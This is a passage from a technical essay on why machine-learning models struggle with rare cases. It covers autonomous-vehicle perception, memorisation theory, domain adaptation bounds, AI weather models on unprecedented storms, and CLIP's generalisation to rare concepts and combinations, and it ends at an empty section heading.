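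Mobileye has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells driving systems, and the companion essay presents Meteor, an in-house tool that finds or generates rare scenes, as the way around the problem. Mobileye also describes solving the long tail as what separates tightly limited robotaxi services from widely adaptable ones. The founders of the argument have held a similar position since at least 2016, when Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argued in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that a single network from camera to steering can need exponentially more examples than a system of separate modules. The figures of 10^20 and 10^40 are best read as illustrations of how sensitive the answer is to a small exponent, though none of this makes the mathematics wrong.

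### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, reach a related conclusion by looking at a single update. They divide events into normal ones and rare, safety-critical ones, and assume that the gradients from normal events average to zero. The gradient estimate is then correct on average whether it includes the normal events or sets their contributions to zero, but setting them to zero makes it much less noisy. If rare events have probability p, and gradients are typically as large for normal events as for rare ones, including the normal events multiplies the variance by at least 1/p. For one-in-a-million events, this makes the typical error at least 1,000 times as large.

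Liu and Feng describe this variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as −log10(p), so the growth is less extreme than it sounds. An event ten times less likely has a rarity 1 higher and ten times the variance.

For perception, the two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Early in training, gradients may well be about equally large for all events, but those from ordinary pedestrians don't average to zero, because the model is still learning from them what a person looks like. Later the gradients from ordinary pedestrians may average to zero, but by then they should also be smaller than those from rare failures. Liu and Feng say neither assumption needs to hold strictly. Their main example is training simulated cars to provoke dangerous situations for testing, where normal driving really does contain almost no useful information.

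Dividing events strictly into normal and critical also leaves out the cases in between. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that learning to predict crashes from crash data alone is statistically inefficient, and that including near misses lowers the variance without more crash data.

### Learning from a single example

Neural networks can fit even a single example of a condition very well, and *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proved that they may have to when the data are long-tailed.

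Under Feldman's definition, a learner memorises an example's label if it is likely to get the label right when the example is in the training sample and unlikely to when the example is left out. The papaya rule from *Understanding Machine Learning* failed because it only memorised. Feldman considers learners that can also pick up general patterns, and asks what they should do with an example that fits none of them.

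Suppose a class such as "pedestrian" consists of many subpopulations, and the learner can't predict the label for a subpopulation until it has seen a member. One image shows a person carrying a large mirror. If such people make up about 1/n of a world from which the developers drew n images, memorising the image will help with others like it. If they are far rarer, or the label is simply wrong, memorising it gains almost nothing. From one image the learner can't tell which of these is true. It must memorise all such examples or lose the useful ones. In Feldman's model, where each type has one correct label, the expected error obeys

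error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a type that has turned up exactly once:

τ = E[α² × (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α × (1 − α)^(n−1)]

where α is the frequency of a type chosen at random. With a heavy tail, many types have frequencies near 1/n, so τ is large enough to matter.

Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 types, where the k-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/k. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their type, and each one the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its error, where n is the number of examples. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error is about 15%, even for a learner that memorises these examples, because by the Good-Turing estimate types missing from the sample also hold about 17% of the probability, and a guess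 among ten labels is wrong nine times in ten. A learner that doesn't fit the examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher, which memorising them can remove.

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory on two standard image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-100. Retraining a network without each image in turn would have taken far too long, so Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and 4,000 on subsets of CIFAR-100. For any training image, they could then compare the networks trained on it with those that weren't.

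About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3, meaning that training on the image raised the chance that a model would classify it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, whereas removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 points. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, and 1,298 of those test images depended this strongly on only one training image.

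In CIFAR-100, removing the training images from all such pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the test images in those pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss, so the training images helped almost only with the test images they were paired with. Some of this benefit was an artefact, because the strongest pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. More than 80% of the pairs had weaker links, and most of these showed similar scenes from different sets. Driving data recorded on the same trip could easily produce the same artefact.

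ImageNet has over a million training images, yet a single one can change what a network gets right, which complicates the signal-to-noise argument. Training repeats that image on every pass, and most ImageNet photographs have a clear label, so the noise should be lower than in the Mobileye construction.

Later work supports the link between memorisation and rare cases, with some qualifications. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image a random extra label and measured how well a small added layer could predict that label from the network's internal representation. They then penalised the network when the prediction succeeded. The penalty raised test accuracy on full ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100. On reduced versions of ImageNet, it helped only when a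 large fraction of the images remained. On a long-tailed version, the penalised network could no longer predict the classes with few examples. The penalty also pushed some memorisation into earlier layers instead of removing it, so the gain on full ImageNet doesn't clearly show that memorisation was harmful there.

Protecting patients' privacy can also make a hospital's model less accurate on unusual cases. Differentially private training caps the gradient of each example and adds random noise, so that no individual record has much influence on the model. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows in theory and in small experiments that both measures suppress memorisation, and that error is much higher on atypical examples than overall.

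Memorising single examples can also help a network handle them in combination. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to add up the values of three images, including some characters that appeared only once. A network that processed each image separately could handle two such characters together if it had memorised them, but one that processed all three images as a single input did much worse.

### Giving rare examples more weight

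Developers don't have to accept the frequencies in their sample. They can reweight it by multiplying the loss of rare examples, which changes the average error from earlier to

R_w = Σ w(z) × p(z) × r(z)

where w(z) is the weight on condition z. The weights could reflect rarity, or the harm that an error would do. Resampling has the same aim but draws rare examples more often. On average the two move the model in the same direction, but a weight of 1,000 produces an occasional huge step, whereas drawing an example 1,000 times as often produces many ordinary ones.

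If resampling raises the probability of a condition from one in a million to one in a thousand, the signal-to-noise formula implies that the number of steps needed falls by a factor of a million. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance* also found that giving rare classes more weight improves plain gradient descent. But resampling only repeats the images already in the data. If only one of them shows a person on crutches, the model may learn the wall behind that person instead of the crutches.

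Resampling also distorts probabilities. A model trained on the resampled data would overstate the odds of the rare condition about a thousandfold. It would predict a probability of about 50% when the true one is 0.1%, and a car might brake unnecessarily. Developers can correct the output if they know the original frequencies, but any capacity the model uses for the rare condition is still unavailable for common ones. Reweighting can also lose its effect late in training. If a network already fits all its examples almost perfectly, multiplying a near-zero loss by 1,000 changes little.

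Liu and Feng report that existing rebalancing methods usually handle ratios of up to about 1,000 between common and rare classes, but that the ratios in safety-critical driving perception often exceed a million.

Worst-group training goes further and drops frequency from the objective. The developer divides the sample into groups, such as night scenes or people on crutches, and training minimises the largest of the groups' average errors:

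minimise max r(z) over all groups z

The training program keeps raising the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss. A very rare condition that the model always gets wrong then dominates the objective, even if it added little to the average error. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat on common groups, and developers must know which group each example belongs to.

Small groups are a particular problem because an average over three images is unreliable, and if one is mislabelled, training may concentrate on an error that no correct model could remove. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua object that a single mislabelled example can derail boosting, an older technique that repeatedly increases the weight of individual failures, and that boosting can't go beyond the training set. They propose averaging over many variations within each named scenario and then taking the worst case across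 scenarios, which requires a way to find or generate the variations. Single examples are difficult because, as Feldman's result shows, a useful rare example and a worthless outlier can look the same.

These methods can't help with a condition that has no examples. Reweighting has no examples to weight, resampling has none to draw, and an empty group has no average error to minimise. If the recordings contain nobody on crutches, the model can detect such a person only if what it learned from other people generalises to them.

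## How far a model can go beyond what it was shown

Developers want to know in advance when a model will handle a condition missing from its training data, but learning theory offers little guidance.

### What a bound on the average error covers

The guarantee from *Understanding Machine Learning* limits only the average error, the sum of p(z) × r(z) over all conditions. None of these terms can be negative, so if the average is at most ε, each of them must be too. Dividing by p(z) gives the most that the guarantee can tell developers about one particular condition:

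r(z) ≤ ε / p(z)

Suppose ε is 0.003%, to match the 99.997% target. If half of all encounters happen by day, the model gets at most 0.006% of the daytime encounters wrong. For a one-in-a-million condition, the formula gives a limit of 3,000%, so the model could get every such encounter wrong and still meet the target. Guaranteeing that it fails in at most a tenth of them would take an ε of 0.00001%. The number of examples in the theorem grows as 1/ε, so this would require 300 times as much data. If the developers excluded a condition from their recordings, its probability in the sample's distribution is zero and the formula gives no limit.

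### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem makes the problem look worse. Suppose each image in a finite set either shows a pedestrian or doesn't, and a learner knows the labels of fewer than half of them. Take one image whose label it doesn't know. For every labelling of the set that makes the learner right about this image, another labelling differs only in this image's label and makes the learner wrong. The learner gives the same answer in both cases because it was shown the same labels. Averaged over all possible labellings, any learner is therefore right about this image half the time.

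The version in *Understanding Machine Learning* replaces this average with a worst case. For every learner, there is a distribution on which some rule makes no errors, but the learner has at least a one in seven chance of an error rate of 12.5% or more.

The coin-toss result doesn't prove that models must fail on conditions they haven't seen, because it depends on giving every possible labelling equal weight, and almost all of those labellings are noise. In a typical one, brightening a single pixel changes the correct answer about half the time. In real photographs, nearly identical images almost always show the same thing, and a model built on that assumption does far better than chance.

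The theorem does show that data alone can't justify a prediction about a condition absent from the data. The learner also needs an assumption that fits the world. Some of these assumptions are part of a network's design. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filters at every position in an image, which amounts to assuming that a person looks much the same on the left of the image as on the right. This helps the network recognize pedestrians in unfamiliar positions, but it doesn't help with fog.

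### When the distribution changes

Shai Ben-David, who co-wrote the textbook, has also studied what happens when developers train a model on one distribution and use it on another. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), he and five colleagues proved a bound that holds for any rule h the learner might choose:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d + λ

Let S stand for clear days, when the developers recorded, and T for fog. The first two symbols are the rule's error in fog and its error on clear days. For any two rules the learner could have chosen, the rate at which they disagree may differ between fog and clear days, and d is the largest such difference across all pairs. λ is the lowest sum of clear-day error and fog error that any one of these rules achieves.

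The proof takes three steps.

1. Let h* be the rule that achieves λ. In fog, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two rules disagree.
2. The two rules disagree in fog at most d more often than on clear days.
3. On clear days, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

The error of h on foggy images is therefore at most its error on clear days plus d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the two errors of h*. With a clear-day error of 1%, a d of 5% and a λ of 2%, the model would get at most 8% of foggy images wrong.

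Developers can estimate d from unlabelled foggy images, because checking whether two rules disagree requires no correct answers, but they need labelled foggy images to estimate λ. Without any foggy images, they can't estimate either. A large network also has so many possible settings that some pair probably agrees on every clear image and disagrees on every foggy one. In that case d is 100% and the bound is useless, although the network may still work well in fog.

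A second paper from 2010, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* by Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, shows that no method can avoid these requirements. The learner has labelled images from the first distribution and unlabelled ones from the second. The paper proves that guaranteeing low error on the second distribution requires both d and λ to be small, even under the common assumption that the right label for an image doesn't depend on which distribution it came from.

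A small λ is not enough. Suppose, for example, that two worlds produce the same images, on clear days and in fog, but a foggy image shows a pedestrian in one world exactly when it doesn't in the other. If the learner can represent the right rule for each world, λ is zero in both. The learner's data are also the same in both, so its error rates in fog add up to 100%, and in at least one world it is wrong about at least half the foggy images. The paper also describes pairs of tasks with the same training data where reweighting the labelled images to resemble the new distribution improves results on one task and makes them much worse on the other.

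The two foggy worlds are as artificial as the noise in the no-free-lunch theorem. Real fog hides and blurs people according to fixed physical rules, and a model might have learned enough from other conditions to detect people in fog. Researchers can investigate this by leaving a condition out of the training data and then testing the model on it.

### Removing the strongest storms

Weather forecasting suits this kind of experiment because decades of records cover the whole globe and anyone can compare a forecast with what happened. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied gray swans, which are events that are physically possible but missing from the record. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and then repeats the step from its own prediction.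 FourCastNet learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

Sun and colleagues removed every moment from the 1979 to 2015 record when the air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the training data. To check whether having less data was itself the problem, they made another dataset by deleting a random quarter of the record while keeping every strong storm. Two more datasets left out strong storms only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of these four datasets and five on the full record.

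The test covered 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa), the study's threshold for Category 5. One was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day. Models trained on strong storms predicted Lee's rapid strengthening, but about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts showed its pressure falling below 970 hPa. Forecasts from models trained without strong storms all showed Lee weakening at first, and none showed its pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days.

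The pattern held across all 20 storms. Predicted strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hectopascals, the lowest tropical pressure in the altered training data. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than that, the model predicted that it would weaken. Nothing in the output indicated a problem, so a forecaster would have seen a confident prediction of a moderate storm. The usual measures of global accuracy did not reveal the problem either, because these models predicted ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of strong cyclones as well as the others did.

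Models that lacked strong storms in only one ocean did much better there. They predicted that every test storm in that ocean would strengthen, often to well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong storms from that region did about as well as those trained on the full record. These results surprised Sun and colleagues, because the inputs implicitly reveal location, so a model could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

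The altered record still contained plenty of mid-latitude storms with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but these didn't help the models the way strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from heat released by condensing water, while a mid-latitude storm draws it from temperature differences between air masses, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

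The experiment is unusually well controlled but has limits. Going from Category 2 to Category 5 is a large jump, so the models might still be able to forecast a storm slightly stronger than any in their training data. Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, partly because it takes little compute to train, though they expect the result to apply to newer models that learn in a similar way.

### Local records and global records

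In April 2024, a storm dropped about 60 mm of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours. The highest total in the training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted over 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, predicted less than 33 mm five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead.

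The storm was unprecedented for Dubai, but similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere had brought as much rain or more. A model could have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai or applied what it learned from strong ones in other places, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. To find out which, they trained GraphCast further on an altered record in which similar storms outside the Dubai area never produced more than 30 mm in 12 hours. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly.

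GraphCast had therefore relied on storms elsewhere. The evidence that it cannot extrapolate is weaker, because capping the rain left the storms in the record, creating false examples in which powerful storms produced modest rain. A model that learned from these examples would predict too little rain for Dubai even if it could have extrapolated from an accurate record.

GraphCast also underestimated very heavy rain that was within the range of its training data. That data included similar storms with up to 126 mm in 12 hours, but for five test storms with more than 90 mm, GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm. One reason is that it was trained to minimise squared error. If heavy rain could fall in either of two places, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is moderate rain in both. Some of what looks like a failure to extrapolate may therefore be a side effect of this averaging.

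That possibility is central to a dispute about record-breaking weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case from 2018 and 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a point on the map broke that point's record for the month. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020, counting each point and time separately. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, with HRES, a high-resolution run of the physics-based model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models were mostly better on average, but HRES was better on the records at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record fell, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit.

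Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that this compares two different kinds of forecast. If 34°C and 40°C are equally likely, a model trained on squared error predicts 37°C, while a single run of a physics-based model gives one possible outcome, which may well be the extreme one. They instead compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. In 2022, between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For WeatherNext 2, a recent AI model that produces ensembles, the figure was 9% to 17%.

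This advantage depends partly on which dataset is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used the starting conditions of HRES as their reference, which lack about half of the heat records in ERA5. With ERA5 as the reference, the AI models lost much of their lead and were worse than the physics-based ensemble on some measures. They did better again when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. Simple statistical correction also cut the share of records that the physics-based ensemble missed to between 9% and 16%, though the AI models kept their lead on more complete scores.

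The comparison covers only temperature in one year, but it weakens the claim that AI models are worse than physics-based models at forecasting record heat. As Wessel and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that AI models can extrapolate. A temperature that breaks London's record would be ordinary in many other places, so a model could predict it by translocation, applying what it learned from those places to London.

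With cyclones, the newer models are better at predicting where a storm will go than how strong it will be. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, but still underestimated the strongest winds. Unusual paths can also be a problem. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly.

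The problem with wind strength comes at least partly from the training data, since ERA5 understates cyclone winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model also trained on a dedicated cyclone database, and reports that the model predicts intensity better than specialised regional models. But nobody removed strong storms from the training data for these comparisons, so they can't show whether a newer model would pass the test FourCastNet failed.

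### Removing a visual style

Older image-recognition networks trained mostly on photographs did badly on sketches and paintings. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions from the web, did far better. It may have trained on sketches and paintings, since the web is full of them, though many researchers took its results as a sign that it could generalise to new styles.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated the two explanations. They labelled thousands of images as photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous, then trained software on these labels to sort about 200 million web images. They kept only the images it sorted with high confidence, which left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on equal-sized datasets that mixed the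 two in different proportions, and tested them on images sorted the same way.

| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but had almost no effect on accuracy on photographs. Renditions made up an estimated 8% to 14% of the random web images, or about 5 to 8 million. On most rendition tests, models trained on photographs were about 0.4 times as accurate as models trained on random web images, and this ratio stayed about the same as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. Adding photographs therefore didn't close the gap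 within that range.

A score of 17.8% is well above guessing, because the tests include hundreds of classes. Some of that score could be due to leakage, since the sorting software was about 98% precise and as many as a million of the 57 million images it labeled as photographs may be something else. But much of what CLIP learned from photographs was useful for drawings once it had some drawings to learn from. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to photograph collections of different sizes, the models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

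In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared training methods designed for unfamiliar distributions on seven collections of datasets. They found that ordinary training to lower the average error, when done carefully, worked as well as any of them. They also point out that developers have to choose between versions of a model, so a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose without access to the new distribution.

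### Too many combinations

Storms and drawing styles are single things that a researcher can remove from the training data. Many failures on the road involve ordinary things in an unfamiliar combination, and there are far too many combinations to record. Suppose a scene is described by 20 factors, such as the light, the weather, the road surface and a pedestrian's clothing, each with five possible values. There are then 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, possible scenes. A million images would cover at most one in 95 million of them.

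*Deep Nets* (2018), by Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu, argues that because of this kind of combinatorial explosion, even very large datasets can't represent the complexity of the real world. *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (2017) had already claimed that developers will "never have enough data both to train, and to test" black-box vision systems. It shows a deep network failing to recognise an object when others partly cover it, and attributes this to the network's dependence on the object's usual surroundings.

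Yuille and Liu make an exception for medical images, where the surroundings vary little. The pancreas, for example, is always close to the duodenum. This reduces the number of combinations, but a disease that a hospital sees once in ten years is still just as rare in the data.

The size of the number is weaker evidence than it seems. If each of Mobileye's eight million cars recorded a different scene every second, together they would record all 9.5 × 10^13 in about 138 days. Adding a second pedestrian with 20 factors of their own would extend this to 36 trillion years, so the conclusion depends heavily on what is counted. A sample also doesn't need to contain every combination to represent a distribution. An opinion poll can be accurate without including every possible mix of age, job and home town, and a random sample of scenes can likewise measure a model's average error. Yuille and Liu's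 argument is stronger for particular rare combinations, because they barely affect the average.

A model may not need to see the combinations. Twenty factors with five values each have only 100 values in total, and a model that learned to recognise each value separately could handle a combination it had never seen.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, work out when this is possible. A network represents each image internally as a list of numbers. In the ideal case, the representation of a red square is the sum of one part for "red" and another for "square":

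u(red, square) = u(red) + u(square)

If this holds for every colour and shape, a network can work out combinations it has never seen:

u(red, square) = u(red, circle) − u(blue, circle) + u(blue, square)

Uselis and colleagues prove that, with representations of this kind, two combinations for each value are enough to get all the others right. With ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 combinations out of 100. But the proof assumes the network already has these representations, which it must learn from data. In their experiments, networks trained from scratch learned them only when the training images included a wide variety of values and combinations. More images of the same combinations didn't help.

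The tests favored the networks. Each involved only two factors, usually in simple artificial images, and Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its score on the test. Even so, CLIP and other large pretrained models made mistakes on unseen combinations, though they did better than chance. Even in a web collection of 400 million images, plausible combinations such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" rarely or never occur.

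Variety also helped in earlier work on viewpoints. In *When and how convolutional neural networks generalize to out-of-distribution category–viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify both an object and the angle it was seen from, leaving out some object–angle pairs. With the total number of images fixed, networks did much better on the missing pairs when their training covered more of the other pairs. Using separate networks for objects and angles also helped with missing pairs, although a shared network was better on familiar ones.

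Networks trained without varied views of an object can depend heavily on the usual view. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn, Li and colleagues rotated computer models of familiar objects and found that networks that easily recognised the objects in normal poses misclassified them in 97% of possible poses. Those networks are old, and most of the poses seldom occur on a road. But a driverless car should still recognise a bus lying on its side as an obstacle.

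### When a combination changes the meaning

Recognising each part of a scene isn't enough if the right response depends on how the parts combine. In Koopman's stop-sign example, a pedestrian's hand on a fixed pole changes nothing, but a construction worker's hand on a loose pole means the car must stay stopped. Suppose the training data include three situations: a fixed sign with nobody touching it, a fixed sign with a hand on it, and a loose sign leaning unattended against a truck. None of them requires the car to stay stopped until somebody moves the sign. Even if it identified every object correctly, a model that added up the separate effects of "hand" and "loose pole" would wrongly predict that a hand on a loose pole doesn't require it either.

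Koopman lists several similar cases. A crossing guard's stop paddle applies only when the guard holds it out, and a school bus's stop sign applies only when it is extended. A pupil may also have a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. Developers could train on each of these cases, or they could build in an assumption, such as a rule that a sign counts only if someone is displaying it to traffic. The assumption would cover cases that nobody has recorded, but it would fail wherever it doesn't hold.

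The number of such interactions may be manageable if each involves only a few factors. Twenty factors with five values each have 4,750 possible pairs of values and 142,500 possible triples, and every image contains 1,140 of the triples. If all values were equally common and independent, a million images would show each triple about 8,000 times. But real values are far from equally common. If three features each appear in one scene in a thousand, independently of each other, all three appear in one scene in a billion, and a million separate scenes have only about a 0.1% chance of containing that combination.

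## What happens to errors on rare cases as data grows

Developers can estimate how rarely a combination will appear in a sample by counting combinations, but they have to measure how often a model gets it wrong. The most direct method is to train the same model on samples of increasing size and test every version on the same rare cases. This is expensive, and studies that do it often report only an average error. A cheaper method is to compare a single trained model's accuracy on things that were common in its training data with its accuracy on things that were rare.

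### Common and rare concepts in one model

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues used the cheaper method on several versions of CLIP. They took 4,029 concepts, including objects, scenes and activities, from 27 standard tests, and counted how often each one occurred in web pretraining datasets of 3 million to 400 million captioned images. Pretraining means fitting a model to a very large general collection before adapting it to a particular task. An image counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and an automatic tagger found it in the picture.

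Accuracy was higher for more frequent concepts, and each tenfold increase in frequency went with about the same gain:

accuracy ≈ b + s × log10(f)

Here f is the number of pretraining images that show the concept, b is a constant, and s is the gain from a tenfold increase in f. If s were 5 percentage points, going from 60% to 90% would take a million times as many images. Researchers call CLIP's results "zero-shot" because CLIP gets no labelled examples of the classes it is tested on. Udandarao and colleagues argue that the name is misleading, since CLIP's pretraining data usually includes those classes and CLIP does badly on the ones that rarely appear there.

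The pattern held after the 50 million images most similar to the tests were removed from a dataset of 200 million, and it also appeared in a model pretrained entirely on generated images. A more basic problem remains, because the curve compares different concepts instead of following one concept as its examples increase. The rarest concepts include the worm snake and the tropical kingbird, which are easy to confuse with other snakes and birds. Part of the slope may therefore come from how hard these concepts are to recognize, and a developer who collected ten times as many kingbird photographs might gain more or less than the curve implies.

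The straight line also can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Near that limit, it predicts faster improvement than a power law does. With s at 5 points, the line requires about a million times as much data to cut the error from 40% to 10%, and so does a power law with a scaling exponent of 0.1, the figure in Mobileye's essays. Cutting the error from 10% to 1% then takes about 63 times as much data on the straight line, but 10 billion times as much on the power law.

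Udandarao and colleagues also found that more than two thirds of the concepts were almost negligibly rare, and that the same concepts tended to be rare in every dataset. The correlation in concept frequencies between pairs of four datasets ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, even though the datasets had been collected and filtered in very different ways. Adding another web dataset therefore mostly provides more examples of concepts that are already common.

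Researchers gathered 130,000 images of the 290 least frequent concepts and tested 40 CLIP models on them. The models were up to 20 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet. Among the larger models, however, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet came with about 1.58 additional points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as models improved.

### Rare combinations of common objects

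*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests how well CLIP handles combinations of objects missing from its pretraining data. The test used captions and real photographs whose objects had each appeared in a model's pretraining data, but never all together. CLIP found the photograph that matched a caption about as well for these new combinations as for familiar ones. It did slightly worse at finding the caption for a photograph.

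Wiedemer and colleagues could predict these results from how often each object had appeared separately. They combined the frequencies with a geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. If one object appears in a million images and the other in 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, whereas the ordinary average is about 500,000. The rarer object therefore has a large effect on the prediction. If this is right, developers should collect more images of rare objects and worry less about covering every combination.

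Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, reached a less encouraging result. For each pair of words, they measured how much more often the two shared a caption than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how often two words appear together relative to the frequency of each word, so a pair can have a low PMI even when both words are common. Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with a second thing, and had CLIP identify the object. Its accuracy was 14 points lower on the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest. The gap was only slightly smaller for the largest of four models (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8 points).

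An image generator may draw unusual pairs badly, which would exaggerate the gap. But the gap was still 10 points when Qu and Xie pasted a small picture of the second thing onto real photographs. Further training on photographs made this way cut the gap to 1 point on new ones but made almost no difference on the generated images, so the model had learned to handle one kind of test more than unusual pairs in general.

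The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a search as successful if the right answer was among the top ten, and a model can do that by finding images with one object and keeping those that also contain the other. Naming the object correctly at the first attempt is harder. CLIP may recognise a familiar object in a strange setting, but with lower confidence. Neither test includes a combination that changes the meaning of its parts, such as a worker's hand on a loose stop sign.

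### A hundred times as many images

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested the effect of more data directly in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They collected 100 billion captioned images from the web, then took random subsets of 10 billion and 1 billion. Every model processed 100 billion images during training, counting repeats, so a model trained on the 1 billion subset processed each image about 100 times. Any difference between the models therefore comes from the number of different images, not the amount of training.

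The results below are for their largest model. In the tests marked "ten examples", the classifier also had ten labelled images of each class.

| Test | Error with 1 billion images | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Bird species (ten examples) | 41.6% | 39.1% | 36.3% |
| Types of tissue in bowel-cancer samples (ten examples) | 25.2% | 26.2% | 25.9% |
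| Household objects from around the world | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Where a household photograph was taken (ten examples) | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion images made no statistically significant difference overall on the standard tests, which draw mostly on Western images. It did significantly improve results on tests of cultural diversity and in seven languages that together account for only 0.8% of the data. Those languages gained more than widely used ones did. This is the best evidence here that more data keeps helping with rare material after scores on the standard tests have levelled off.

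Most of the large gains, however, were in identifying where a photograph was taken. Recognising household objects, which is closer to what a perception system does, improved by only 1.2 points with ten times as much data. Even in the location test, the scaling exponent over the last increase in data was about 0.04. At that rate, halving the error would take about 17 million times as many images. For ImageNet, the exponent over the same increase was about 0.01.

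Wang and colleagues also defined "rare" loosely, grouping whole tests by culture and whole languages by their share of the data, without counting how often each object appeared. Some of the difference between groups may exist because a low score leaves more room to improve, although they found only a weak relationship between score and improvement. Results on single tests are also noisy. On Caltech 101, a standard set of object photographs, the error rose from 6.0% to 8.9% with the largest dataset.

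In the bowel-cancer test, a hundred times as many general web images brought no improvement. The tissue types in that test aren't rare cancers, but microscope images of tissue are a specialised subject. A hospital that wants to detect a rare tumour therefore can't assume that a larger collection of web images will help, and it may need more slides of that tumour or of related ones.

### Tests that stopped being unfamiliar

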